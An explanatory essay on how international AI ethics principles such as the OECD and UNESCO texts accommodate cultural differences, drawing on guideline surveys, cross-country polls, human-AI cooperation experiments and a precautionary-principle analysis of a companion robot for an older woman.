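# How International AI Ethics Principles Accommodate Cultural Differences in Values

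## What shared AI principles are and why values make them hard to write

AI ethics principles are short, general statements of what artificial intelligence should respect or promote, such as fairness, privacy or transparency. States, international bodies, companies and professional societies issue them for people who build AI systems, organisations that use them and governments that may later legislate. An international body has to write one text for countries that disagree about privacy, authority, what people owe their families and communities, and what role a machine may have in a person's life.

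The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, published a representative set of principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The five principles are inclusive growth and well-being; respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a principle that also covers fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Each has a few sentences of detail. Under transparency, for example, those who run AI systems should tell people when they are dealing with one and give anyone it adversely affects enough information to challenge the result.

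Many other bodies have done the same. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* lists principles from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a discussion paper from the Australian government and the "Algo.Rules" from a German foundation and its partner, all from 2019.

### Soft law, treaties and statutes

Almost all of these texts are soft law, meaning they do not legally bind the states or organisations that adopt them. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), a review of 200 guidelines from 37 countries, found that 98 per cent were soft law.

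A Decision of the OECD's Council binds every member that does not abstain. A Recommendation, the form the OECD chose for AI, is a political commitment that binds nobody, though the OECD expects governments that adhere to it to "do their best". A treaty binds the states that join it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024 and describes it as the first international treaty of its kind. A statute also applies to companies and offices inside a country, and courts can enforce it against them. A judge might therefore hear a case against a firm that ignored a transparency requirement in a statute, but would not hear one based only on the same sentence in the OECD's Recommendation.

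In exchange, soft law offers speed and reach. The OECD's expert group, with more than 50 members, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and ministers adopted the Recommendation in May 2019. In June, the leaders of the G20, whose members include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, welcomed principles drawn from it. It is hard to imagine those governments signing a binding treaty on human rights and AI within a month. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, also chose soft law for its Recommendation of November 2021, which an entry in the OECD's policy database (OECD, 2026) describes as a global framework with voluntary implementation.

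The wording still matters, even though nobody enforces it, because national lawmakers borrow from it. Such borrowing is the main way a soft-law principle gains any force. In 2024 the OECD concluded, in an assessment of its own work, that its Recommendation had become a significant reference for national AI policy.

### The same words with different meanings

There is little disagreement about the vocabulary of AI principles. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compared frameworks from the European Union, the United States, China and the engineers' association IEEE, and found transparency, accountability and fairness in all of them. But the American and Chinese texts put more emphasis on staying competitive, and the European ones on making AI trustworthy.

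People start to disagree about AI principles when they ask what the words require. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts in ten countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, New Zealand, Mexico and France, and asked each to define five common values in a way that fitted their own cultural context. Participants described privacy as something a family or community holds jointly. In their accounts, people decide whether to share data by considering the family's reputation and who is asking, and a consent form matters much less. Participants said fairness meant access first ("you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it"), and transparency meant having grounds for trust. One expert described farmers who grew uneasy about sharing their data because nobody could explain how an AI tool had predicted rain.

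Oguine and colleagues use the term "translation gap" for the difference between the intended meaning of a global framework and how people locally understand it. Their fourteen interviews can show that such gaps exist but not how common they are, and the sample includes nobody from Japan, China or Korea, the countries that writers on this subject most often contrast with the West. In a much broader review, *Global AI Ethics* (2019), Hagerty and Rubinov examined more than 800 academic works in over a dozen languages and similarly concluded that "fairness" and "privacy" can mean different things in different places. However, they found so little research on AI itself that they had to rely on studies of mobile phones, social media and surveillance cameras.

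### Universalism, relativism and ethical pluralism

What a drafter should make of these differences depends on an older dispute in moral philosophy, in which three positions matter here.

Universalism is the view that some moral standards apply to everyone, whatever their culture. A universalist about privacy believes that a state wrongs its citizens if it listens in on their homes without good reason, whether they live in Bangkok or Berlin.

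Relativism is the view that moral standards are valid only relative to a culture. A relativist holds that the same listening may be wrong by one society's standards and acceptable by another's, and that there is no further standard for judging between them.

Ethical pluralism is the view that cultures can share some core values while interpreting and ranking them differently. On this view, two societies can both value privacy even if one applies it to individuals and the other to households.

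The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes descriptive from metaethical relativism. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and more significant than the agreements. Metaethical relativism holds that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. A survey could support the descriptive claim without supporting the metaethical one. Even evidence for the descriptive claim can mislead, because two societies may behave differently when they are applying the same value under different conditions, as Wong (1998) points out in *Descriptive relativism*. Relativists answer that this explains some disputes but not many others, such as those over eating animals or the moral status of the foetus.

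In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. This view, relativism, appeals to people writing for many countries partly because it has a reputation for tolerance. But most philosophers deny that tolerance follows from relativism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because "tolerate other societies" is itself a moral judgement. By the relativist's own account, it holds only for societies whose standards already include it.

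A more practical worry, raised in *Cultural Differences as Excuses*, is that bad actors can use deference to local culture to set aside a value such as privacy. They can claim that the culture has no notion of privacy or that it values state intervention more. A consistent relativist would find it hard to object from outside the culture.

Universalists have to explain where their standards come from. *Global ICT‐ethics* (2008) raised the possibility that privacy is a Western value without relevance in other cultures, since the ethics of information technology had developed in the West. The usual reply is to appeal to human rights. In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) thinks this reply is too quick, because cultures that put the community first may not give individual rights the same importance, and governments that see a text based on human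 rights as a new colonialism may block its enforcement. He also rejects relativism, because it removes any basis for criticism or dialogue across cultures.

Pluralism seeks a middle position between the two. Ess, in *East–West Perspectives on Privacy, Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics*, bases it on Aristotle's observation about the word "healthy". A diet is healthy because it produces health, and a working kidney is healthy because it is a sign of health. The two uses differ, but both refer to health. Ess proposes that privacy works in the same way. Western laws protect it as the right of an autonomous individual who takes part in democratic government. China, Hong Kong and Thailand have developed weaker protections, which they justify mainly by the needs of online commerce. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, whom Ess follows here, argues that even Buddhists who regard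 the individual self as an illusion can treat it as real in everyday life, and so have reason to protect its privacy there.

It is unclear how far an interpretation can depart from a principle before it stops being an interpretation of it. Ess concedes that some conflicts cannot be resolved. For example, the customs of a Thai "surveillance state" may keep privacy an interesting idea that never becomes a legal right. For the cases in between, he relies on practical judgement, the skill of a good pilot or physician. That may well be the right answer, but a committee cannot write this kind of judgement into a text.

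### The drafter's problem

A text specific enough to guide action may impose one culture's values, and a text vague enough for everyone may guide nobody.

Suppose a specific principle requires each person's consent before a company records their data. An engineer can apply this rule, but it assumes that privacy belongs to the individual. One of Oguine's interviewees objected to that assumption, complaining that privacy laws "only recognize the individual". Another interviewee made the same complaint about the nudity rules that platforms apply in countries whose own laws differ.

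Human dignity is one of the vaguer principles, and nearly anyone can sign a text that calls for respecting it. Coeckelbergh reports an argument by Rueda and colleagues that the concept is too unspecific to guide anybody, since people have used it both to defend and to oppose developing care robots for the elderly. The OECD's text is also vague, though less so. Its transparency principle calls for plain information about how a system reached its output "where feasible and useful", and for information "appropriate to the context". Somebody has to decide when these conditions are met, and two governments with opposite policies could both report that they comply.

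The dilemma is more serious for some principles than for others. Requiring that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system is fairly specific, yet it is hard to name a culture whose values it offends. Vagueness can also be useful, because it leaves some decisions to national lawmakers. Drafters therefore have to decide, point by point, what the shared text should fix and what it should leave open, and for that they need some general stance towards the technology.

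### Three options

Jecker and Nakazawa (2022), in *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics*, describe three such stances.

Under the precautionary approach, plausible serious harm justifies protective action even before anyone has proved the harm. Drafters who take this approach favor safety when they are uncertain and write with the worst case in mind.

The social-partner approach is based on the view that AI systems and robots can be companions, colleagues or members of society as well as tools. Jecker and Nakazawa describe it as an attempt to make robots allies in building better societies and more flourishing lives. People drafting principles with this approach would write more about the good that relationships between people and machines might do.

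A hybrid framework combines the two. Jecker and Nakazawa prefer it because they consider caution and optimism both valid but incomplete. Caution restrains enthusiasm by drawing attention to worst cases, and optimism helps people see that some risks are worth taking. Jecker and Nakazawa assemble their own combined list of values from an earlier review of 84 documents.

They also link the first two stances to places, with Japan representing the East and optimism about robots, and Europe and North America representing the West and precaution. They chose these societies because they knew them best and because each has had a well-developed robot culture since the Second World War, and they deny that everyone there, or only people there, thinks this way. The link is still a large simplification and should be tested against evidence of what people in particular countries believe. Hagerty and Rubinov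 warn against treating a culture as a fixed list of traits, and note that most Japanese families have been rather unwilling to use robots to care for the elderly, despite efforts to introduce them. A drafter in any of these places can favour either precaution or treating machines as partners.

### A robot for someone who lives alone

The three options differ most visibly in care for older people, and governments have already made plans for it. In Japan's "Society 5.0", a 2016 government blueprint, care robots first provide help with walking, supervision and "support through conversation". Personal robots come later, and households would use them "as family members in daily life".

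Suppose an older woman lives alone, and her local care service offers her a robot that talks with her during the day. The robot eases her loneliness, but it also records their conversations, including what she says about her children and neighbours. Over time she may come to depend on it, so that she makes less effort to see people or would find it hard to lose it.

Drafters who want one principle to cover this robot in every country that signs would have to settle at least the following:

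1. Can she agree to the recording by herself, or do the relatives she talks about have a say? Who may listen to it?
2. May the makers design the robot to seem fond of her, and how often, if ever, must it remind her that it is a machine?
3. Is her attachment to it a harm, a benefit or nobody's business but hers, and who decides that?
4. How much evidence of dependence does an authority need before it restricts the robot, and who has to produce it?
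5. If loneliness is itself a serious harm, must a government that keeps the robot from her justify that too?
6. May the care service send fewer human visitors once the robot is there?
7. Who answers to her if the robot gives her bad advice, or if the company stops supporting it?

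## Do national values about AI differ, and on what?

Questions like these are a problem for drafters of international principles only if people in different countries would answer them differently. The evidence on whether they would comes from organisations' published guidelines, opinion polls, and experiments in which people make choices with real money, and these sources conflict.

### What 84 guidelines list

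In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 documents to learn whether a worldwide agreement on AI ethics was forming. Jecker and Nakazawa took their list of values from that review.

"The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" reviews 84 texts in which an institution took an ethical position on AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena found them through four web pages that link to guidelines, Google searches for six phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and the references in the texts they had already found. They included only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and stopped searching on 23 April 2019.

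One researcher then attached 3,457 tags to passages in these texts, 1,180 of which concerned ethical principles. Two researchers grouped the tags under eleven values, placing "explainability" and "disclosure", for example, under transparency. In the table, non-maleficence means not doing harm and beneficence means doing good. The last column shows the group Jecker and Nakazawa assign each value to.

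| Value | Documents (of 84) | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | Precautionary |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | Precautionary |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% | Precautionary |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | Precautionary |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | Precautionary |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% | Positive |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | Positive |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | Positive |
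| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | Positive |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | Positive |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | Positive |

Jecker and Nakazawa call the first five "majority values" and the other six "minority values". Privacy, a majority value, appears in only six more documents than beneficence, a minority value. Beneficence would have been a majority value too if two more texts had mentioned well-being or the common good, yet it is grouped with solidarity, which appears in 35 fewer documents.

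The categories also differ in breadth. Justice and fairness includes tags such as equality, inclusion, accessibility, diversity, bias and the right to challenge a decision. Non-maleficence includes safety, security, prevention and protection. Dignity and trust each have only one tag, the word itself. A broader category matches more documents, so part of the ranking may come from how the researchers grouped their tags.

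The documents came mostly from rich Western countries. The United States supplied 20, the United Kingdom 14, and the European Union and its member states 19. Japan supplied four, and India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates one each. None came from China or from any single country in Africa or South America. Jobin and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of languages may have skewed the collection towards English.

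### Does the ranking show a Western bias?

Jobin and colleagues found that documents mention avoiding harm about one and a half times as often as doing good. They partly attribute this to negativity bias, the human tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones. Jecker and Nakazawa suggest that the emphasis on avoiding harm may also reflect a Western bias. In their view, the five leading values match the wariness of robots in Western history and fiction, and international guidelines present Western values as universal.

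If they are right, Western documents should favour the five leading values more strongly than Japanese or other Asian documents do. The count cannot show this, because Jobin and colleagues list documents by country and values by frequency but do not break down the values by country. The totals for the first five values would be possible whether all four Japanese documents had mentioned every one of them or none had.

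Jobin and colleagues' footnotes allow a rough check. The four Japanese texts came from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, a ministerial advisory board, a government conference on AI networks, and Sony. Jobin and colleagues cite three of the four as examples under justice and fairness, and three under beneficence. They cite two under each of transparency, non-maleficence, responsibility, privacy and trust, one under each of autonomy, sustainability and dignity, and none under solidarity. These are minimum figures, since the footnotes do not name every document that mentions a value. They suggest that the Japanese texts covered doing good, fairness, harm and privacy much as other countries' texts did, although four documents are too few to support a broad conclusion.

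A later count, *Worldwide AI Ethics*, does separate the continents. It covers 200 documents, including 69 from North America, 63 from Western Europe, 11 from China and eight from Japan. The same five principles lead in North America and Europe: transparency, reliability, justice, accountability and privacy. In Asia, a combined category of beneficence and non-maleficence ranks fifth, appearing in 74 per cent of documents, and accountability ranks sixth, at 70 per cent. The sample has only 23 documents from East Asia, so the gap between fifth and sixth place is roughly one document.

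Only 34 per cent of American documents mention beneficence or non-maleficence, less than half the Asian share. That gap is too large to put down to chance, even with so few Asian texts, and it is the best support in these counts for the idea that Asian authors write more about what AI can do for people. But the category mixes doing good with avoiding harm, so the gap could just as well mean that Asian authors write more about harm, which would count against Jecker and Nakazawa.

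Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, searched 100 sets of principles from 29 countries for keywords and recorded which countries used each one. In Asia, transparency appeared in the principles of eight countries, accountability in seven, safety, security and privacy in six each, and fairness, explainability and responsibility in four each. None of the six "positive" values comes near the top of this list. The Japanese principles contained transparency, accountability, safety, security, privacy and responsibility, all of which sound precautionary. However, a keyword search may fail to count a text as being about doing good if it promises prosperity and long life without using the word "beneficence".

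On balance, the ranking is poor evidence of a Western bias, because much the same protective values rank highest in Asian documents. Jecker and Nakazawa could reply that Asian authors learned the list from the West, and some evidence supports this. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* found 110 academic works on AI ethics in China that referred to ethical guidelines. More than half of them referred to guidelines or rules from the European Union, and only 26 per cent to guidelines from the Chinese government. If Asian drafters borrow from European texts in the same way, similar lists do not prove that people independently hold similar values.

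A simpler and better-supported complaint about these collections is that they leave out most of the world. China published about 102,000 papers on AI in 2019 and the United States about 74,000, yet *Worldwide AI Ethics* contains 11 Chinese guidelines and 58 American ones. Its researchers attribute this to the limited number of languages they know and to not knowing where to look. They also found only one African document, although 17 of the African Union's 55 members had written values into laws on data protection and privacy, which a search for guidelines misses.

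### The same word in Chinese and European principles

Such counts rely on a word meaning the same thing wherever it appears. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, tested that assumption by comparing eight principles from a Chinese government committee on AI governance with seven requirements from the European Commission's expert group on AI. Both lists include fairness, privacy, safety and transparency.

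On privacy, the European text protects personal data from companies and the state, while the Chinese text protects it only from companies and malicious outsiders and leaves the state with full access. On fairness, the European text focuses on people who may suffer discrimination because of their gender, ethnicity or disability. The Chinese text calls for upgrading all industries, narrowing the gap between regions and stopping anyone from monopolising data.

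The texts also differ in how much they demand. The Europeans say AI "must be fair", while the Chinese committee asks developers to eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". The Europeans require transparency, while the Chinese call for continuously improving it. Fung describes the same pattern for safety in *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?*, a shorter version of the comparison. The Chinese guidelines call for continued improvement in safety, and the European ones call for a fall-back plan.

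Privacy is the hardest of these differences for drafters of international principles to handle. Chinese and European officials could both sign a statement that everyone should respect privacy in AI, but on these readings it would restrain the police in Europe and not in China. Fairness is easier because drafters can ask governments both to help poor regions and to protect minorities.

Fung and Etienne attribute these differences to culture. They trace the Chinese text to a Confucian tradition of trusting the heads of state and family, and mention that Chinese parents routinely look at their children's personal information to guide them. They trace the European text to the Enlightenment and the memory of totalitarian government. They cite surveys in which Chinese citizens express high trust in their government, as evidence that these citizens accept the state's access to their data.

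The cultural explanation may be partly right, but a more obvious one is that a committee working for a government has good reason not to restrict that government, whatever its citizens think. A shared tradition also does not ensure a shared attitude. Fung and Etienne note that Japan has a Buddhist and Confucian background similar to China's, and that the Japanese trust their government less than the Germans trust theirs. Traditions also change. In 1919 the May Fourth Movement in China rejected Confucian values in favour of science and democracy, and Chinese leaders returned to the Confucian ideal of a "harmonious society" only much later.

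Asian governments also disagree with each other about privacy. *Worldwide AI Ethics* repeats an example from an earlier review. A 2018 Chinese white paper mentions that AI can gather more information from people than they have consented to give, apparently without treating this as a conflict with privacy. An Indian government paper from the same year proposes making the population aware enough to give effective consent. On this point, the Indian paper is closer to the European text than to the Chinese one.

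Official principles are also an uncertain guide to what governments do. Fung and Etienne cite a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study that found AI surveillance systems in 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. Many of the democracies using these systems presumably have strong privacy principles.

### What people tell pollsters

Surveys reflect public opinion more directly than official documents do. Writers on this subject most often cite a 2020 Pew Research Center survey that asked people whether "computer systems designed to imitate human behaviors" had been good for their society. Jecker and Nakazawa report that 72 per cent of respondents in Singapore said yes, as did 69 per cent in South Korea, 67 per cent in India, 66 per cent in Taiwan and 65 per cent in Japan. In the United States, 47 per cent said yes, and only 41 per cent approved of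 using robots to automate jobs. Fung and Etienne add France, where 37 per cent thought AI had been good for society and 47 per cent thought it had been bad.

This is a clear difference in the direction Jecker and Nakazawa expect, but it is easy to exaggerate. Fung and Etienne write that more than half of the EU's population has a negative view of AI. Their own figures do not support this, since they describe French opinion as particularly negative, and even in France the figure was below half.

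Other surveys from those years also found favourable attitudes to AI in China. Fung and Etienne cite a September 2018 Ipsos poll in which about 70 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI. They also cite a comparison of Chinese, German and British participants, in which the Chinese participants scored highest on acceptance and lowest on fear.

All these figures are out of date. Pew's 2020 respondents answered two years before ChatGPT appeared, and many were probably thinking of factory robots, search engines or films. The results show that the Japanese public was more optimistic than the American public before chatbots became common, but drafters cannot use them to tell where Japan stands in 2026.

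Even then, there were reasons to doubt that Japan was optimistic. *Designing for culturally responsive social robots* describes a survey of Dutch, Chinese, German, Mexican, American and Japanese participants in which the Japanese were significantly more concerned than the others about the negative effect of robots on society. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, mention a review of 50 studies which found that people in Japan and Korea encounter robots more often than people in the United States, Australia and France, but see them less positively. Karpus and colleagues suggest that familiarity may have given people in Japan and Korea more realistic expectations.

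These findings can be reconciled with Pew's because the surveys asked different things. Pew asked about computer systems and society in general, and a person can welcome AI as a source of economic growth without wanting a robot in the house. Karpus and colleagues also cite a study in which more people in Japan than in the United States believed that robots can feel and express emotions, but that belief could make someone either fond of robots or worried about them.

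The results for Korea are just as mixed. *Designing for culturally responsive social robots* reports a survey in which Japanese students assumed that humanoid robots had human characteristics and therefore social roles, while Korean students felt more negative about robots' social influence. In another survey, of parents in Japan, Korea and Spain, Korean parents were the least resistant to robots as classroom tutors. It is hard to infer a single Korean attitude from these answers, let alone an Asian one. They suggest that people judge a robot by the job it would do, which is a reason to write separate guidance for classrooms and for care at home.

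### How people treat machines when money is at stake

People may treat machines differently from how they talk about them. In 2016, for example, the Moral Machine study asked people from more than 200 countries for their ethical views on self-driving cars. Karpus and colleagues cite it as a warning that judgements about AI differ considerably between cultures, but its participants judged hypothetical cases, and their answers had no consequences for them.

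Karpus and colleagues therefore used two games from economics, in which players earn points that the researchers convert into money. In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player choose between sharing, which gives each player 70, and being selfish, which gives the second player 100 and the first player nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same moment. Each earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does.

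Between June and August 2021, the researchers recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people in the United States who had played the same games in an earlier study. Each person played one game once and knew whether the other player was a human or an AI. The researchers described the AI as "being developed to be sensitive to outcomes of its decisions" much as people are, and set it to cooperate as often as human players in the same role had. The table gives the percentage of people who cooperated.

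| Role | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68 | 79 | 74 | 78 |
| Trust game, second player | 66 | 56 | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41 | 42 | 49 | 36 |

The clearest test is the second player's choice in the Trust game. This player already knows that the first player has cooperated, so a selfish choice cannot be self-defence. Three quarters of Americans shared the money with a human who had cooperated, but only a third shared it with an AI that had. In Japan the gap was ten percentage points, which could be due to chance. In a statistical model, the odds of cooperating with an AI, relative to a human, were about 3.9 times as high in Japan as in the United States. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 10.6, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure, but we can't tell how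 large it is with much precision.

The Prisoner's Dilemma results show a similar difference between the countries, but it was not statistically significant. Expectations do not explain the pattern. Over both games, 57 per cent of the Japanese and 63 per cent of the Americans predicted that the AI would cooperate, a difference that could also be chance. Many Americans took advantage of the AI even though most expected it to cooperate.

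The researchers also asked the players to rate their feelings afterwards on a scale from 0 to 6. Among players who had exploited an AI, the Japanese rated their guilt at 2.5 on average and the Americans at 0.7. Americans felt guiltier after exploiting a human, at 1.5, while the Japanese felt about equally guilty in both cases.

The claim in the paper's abstract that the exploitation of cooperative machines is "absent in Japan" is too strong. If an effect of the size observed in Japan was real, the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting it. The study offers decent evidence that Japanese players exploited machines less than American players did, but it remains unclear whether they exploited machines less than they exploited people, equally, or slightly more.

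The reason for the difference is also unclear. Karpus and colleagues suggest that Japanese players may believe machines have feelings, a possibility connected to the history of robots in Japan. But the players may also have cared more about their reputation, or imagined that a person would gain from the AI's winnings, although nobody actually gained from them. Real care and delivery robots belong to companies, which might lead people to treat them better or worse. The Japanese players came from a single website for online work, and more than two thirds were men. The study defines "culture" only as the country where a person lives.

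Researchers have found the same exploitation of machines in the United Kingdom as in the United States. Karpus and colleagues also cite a study from China in which people considered it more acceptable to mistreat a self-driving vehicle than one with a human driver. On this question Chinese participants resemble Americans more than they resemble the Japanese, so the results do not divide East from West.

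Even the basic finding that people cooperate less with machines depends on the situation. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), participants cooperated with humans 52 per cent of the time and with AI agents 49 per cent of the time, a difference that was not significant. The AI's assigned gender did affect how people behaved. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that AI does not consistently strengthen or weaken cooperation, and that much depends on the structure of the interaction and the institutions around it. An experiment with one kind of game in two countries therefore cannot show how people in either country treat machines in general.

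Studies of human-like AI are closer to the case of the older woman and her companion robot than games about money are, and they also find differences between countries. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Chinese participants rated a service robot as more human-like and warmer than American participants did, but no more competent. If this holds for companion robots, the same design could encourage more attachment in one country than in another, and a rule against designs that seem too human would have to specify whose perceptions count.

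*The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* found that users in Eastern countries used more emotional words, both positive and negative, than Western users when writing to a chatbot about depressive moods. This is surprising because other research finds that East Asians tend to hold back their emotions with other people to keep the peace. Perhaps some of them tell a chatbot things they would not tell a relative, which would make the chatbot more useful to them and its record of the conversation more sensitive. The finding is not settled, because an earlier study of Twitter posts by people with depression found less sadness, anger and anxiety among users in countries such as India and South Africa than among British and American users.

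The broadest of these experiments, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), studied 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied how human-like an AI was. A more human-like design led people to see the AI as more like a person, but its effects on engagement and trust diverged. It would therefore be risky for drafters to assume that human-like design always wins people's trust or always manipulates them.

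That study also shows how hard it is to measure national differences. The researchers could detect small effects of the design (about 0.16 of a standard deviation) when they pooled all six countries. Within one country, they had only about 100 people for each version of the AI and could reliably detect only effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more, so they call their within-country comparisons exploratory. A study with 400 participants per country is large for this field, so differences between two nations reported in smaller studies deserve some suspicion.

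### Differences within countries

Two countries can differ on average even when most of the disagreement is within each country, as in the Pew figures that Jecker and Nakazawa quote. If one Japanese and one American respondent were picked at random, they would agree about half the time on whether AI had been good for society. About one time in six, only the American would say that it had.

A standard measure of the difference between two groups is the share of the variation in a yes-or-no answer that group membership accounts for. For groups of equal size, this share is *d*² ÷ (4 × *m* × (1 − *m*)), where *d* is the difference between the two proportions and *m* is their average. For Japan and the United States, it is 0.18² ÷ (4 × 0.56 × 0.44), or about 3 per cent. For Singapore and France, the two countries furthest apart among those above, it is 12 per cent. For the second players who faced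 an AI in the Trust game, it is about 5 per cent. In each case, most of the variation is between people who live in the same country.

Small percentages of this kind can still matter in politics because governments pay attention to majorities. In 2020, 65 per cent of the Japanese respondents approved of what AI had done for society, compared with 47 per cent of the Americans. A negotiator may therefore represent a real national difference while speaking for only a little over half of the people at home.

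Documents also vary within countries and regions. According to *Worldwide AI Ethics*, the most common principle in the United States after the leading five is freedom and autonomy, which appears in 38 per cent of documents. In the United Kingdom it is cooperation, fair competition and open source, at 46 per cent. In 2014 the leading values were fairness, reliability and dignity, and transparency was not in the top ten. By 2018 transparency was the dominant concern. National cultures do not change that much in four years, so fashion, scandals and new technology must account for some of what the guidelines contain.

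Priorities also differ by type of organisation. Across the 200 documents, governments mentioned transparency most often (in 90 per cent of their texts), companies mentioned reliability (88 per cent), and civil society groups mentioned fairness (88 per cent). Jobin and colleagues found similar differences in their smaller collection, where data protection offices and non-profit organisations recommended audits to make AI transparent, while companies mostly recommended technical solutions. Companies were also much less likely to mention discrimination than fairness or bias. A ministry, a company and a charity from the same country could easily bring different priorities to a negotiation, and a delegation that contains only the ministry will present the ministry's priorities as the nation's.

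## The precautionary approach

People disagree so much about values, within countries as well as between them, that drafters may find it easier to start with what people fear from AI than with what they hope for. Drafters then need a rule for when a fear justifies action, because governments rarely have proof when they must decide.

### The rule

Jecker and Nakazawa take such a rule from the ethicist Hughes. Slightly reworded, it runs:

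*If evidence stronger than E shows that an activity will cause harm worse than S, take action A.*

E is the threshold of evidence a government requires before it acts, which can range from a few reports of trouble and a believable account of the cause to large trials. S is a threshold for seriousness, which depends on how many people suffer and how badly. A is the precaution, such as a warning label, a further study, a limit on use or a ban. The rule becomes stricter as E or S falls, and as A becomes more drastic.

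E has to be lower than scientific certainty, or the rule would add little. Scientists mostly try to avoid false positives (believing in an effect that does not exist), but regulators may have more to fear from false negatives (missing a real effect). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger to the lungs for lack of proof, and by the time researchers had established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

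*Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) distinguishes three versions of the precautionary principle. In the weakest, uncertainty about a risk does not justify inaction. Governments adopted a version like this in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In a stronger version, uncertainty is itself a reason to act. The strongest puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, so a company would have to show its care robot was safe before selling it. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists combined the two stronger versions in a statement at the 1998 Wingspread conference.

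Critics often present this range as a dilemma in which the weak version is empty and the strong one irrational. Steel sets out to answer it in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Calling the weak version empty seems unfair, since the asbestos case shows that officials gain something when they can tell a manufacturer that missing proof is no defence. But the weak version leaves open which action to take, which Wiener and Rogers consider the real question. This is partly an advantage for an international body, since a government can sign the weak version without knowing what it will later have to do.

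Steel's own version lies in between. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators set the threshold of harm, the standard of evidence and the precaution in relation to one another, under two conditions. The precaution must not be one that the same rule would also prohibit, and regulators must choose the cheapest precaution that meets this condition.

### One rule and two verdicts

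The care robot from earlier shows how much depends on the thresholds. All the figures are invented. Suppose a trial gives officials in two countries the same estimate, a 40 per cent chance that the robot will reduce the average user's human company by four hours a week. Both countries have adopted Hughes's rule, and for both, action A is to withdraw the robot from public care services.

| | Country X | Country Y |
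|---|---|---|
| E: act only if the chance of harm is above | 25% | 60% |
| S: act only if the weekly loss of company is above | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| Estimate from the trial | 40% chance of losing 4 hours | 40% chance of losing 4 hours |
| Verdict | Withdraw the robot | Keep the robot |

Both governments could truthfully report that they follow the precautionary principle. An international text that stated the rule without specifying E and S would be compatible with both decisions.

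The two thresholds also create different kinds of disagreement. Suppose a larger trial raised the estimate from 40 to 70 per cent. The evidence would now be strong enough for Country Y, but Y would still keep the robot because a loss of four hours is below its threshold of five. If the countries differed only over E, the new trial would end their disagreement. A trial cannot settle a difference over S, because that is a disagreement about how bad it is to spend less time with other people.

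Precautionary principles seldom set numerical thresholds. They use words such as "plausible" and "serious" instead, which signatories can agree on more easily, but they are less likely to notice when they mean different things by them.

### How precaution appears in AI principles

One common form of the precautionary approach is a duty to assess risks in advance. *Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019) collects 22 sets of principles, including a 2016 European Parliament text on robotics that mentions the precautionary principle. The Parliament's text says that the operation of any robotic system should be based on a thorough risk assessment, and that the risk of harm should normally be no greater than in ordinary life. This is a loose value for S, since someone who lives alone may already be quite lonely in ordinary life.

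The Future of Life Institute's 2017 Asilomar principles call for efforts against catastrophic risks "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is usually the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a small chance of an enormous harm can warrant as much effort as a large chance of a modest one.

Other principles reserve some decisions for people, especially those nobody could undo. The European Parliament's reversibility principle says that designers should program robots to distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones and let users undo the last step. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation goes further and says that people should make the final decision when the effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. Under that rule, a care robot might reorder groceries by itself, but a person would have to decide whether its owner should move into a nursing home.

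*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites two related provisions that let people intervene while a system is running. Under the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The OECD's principles call for ways to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

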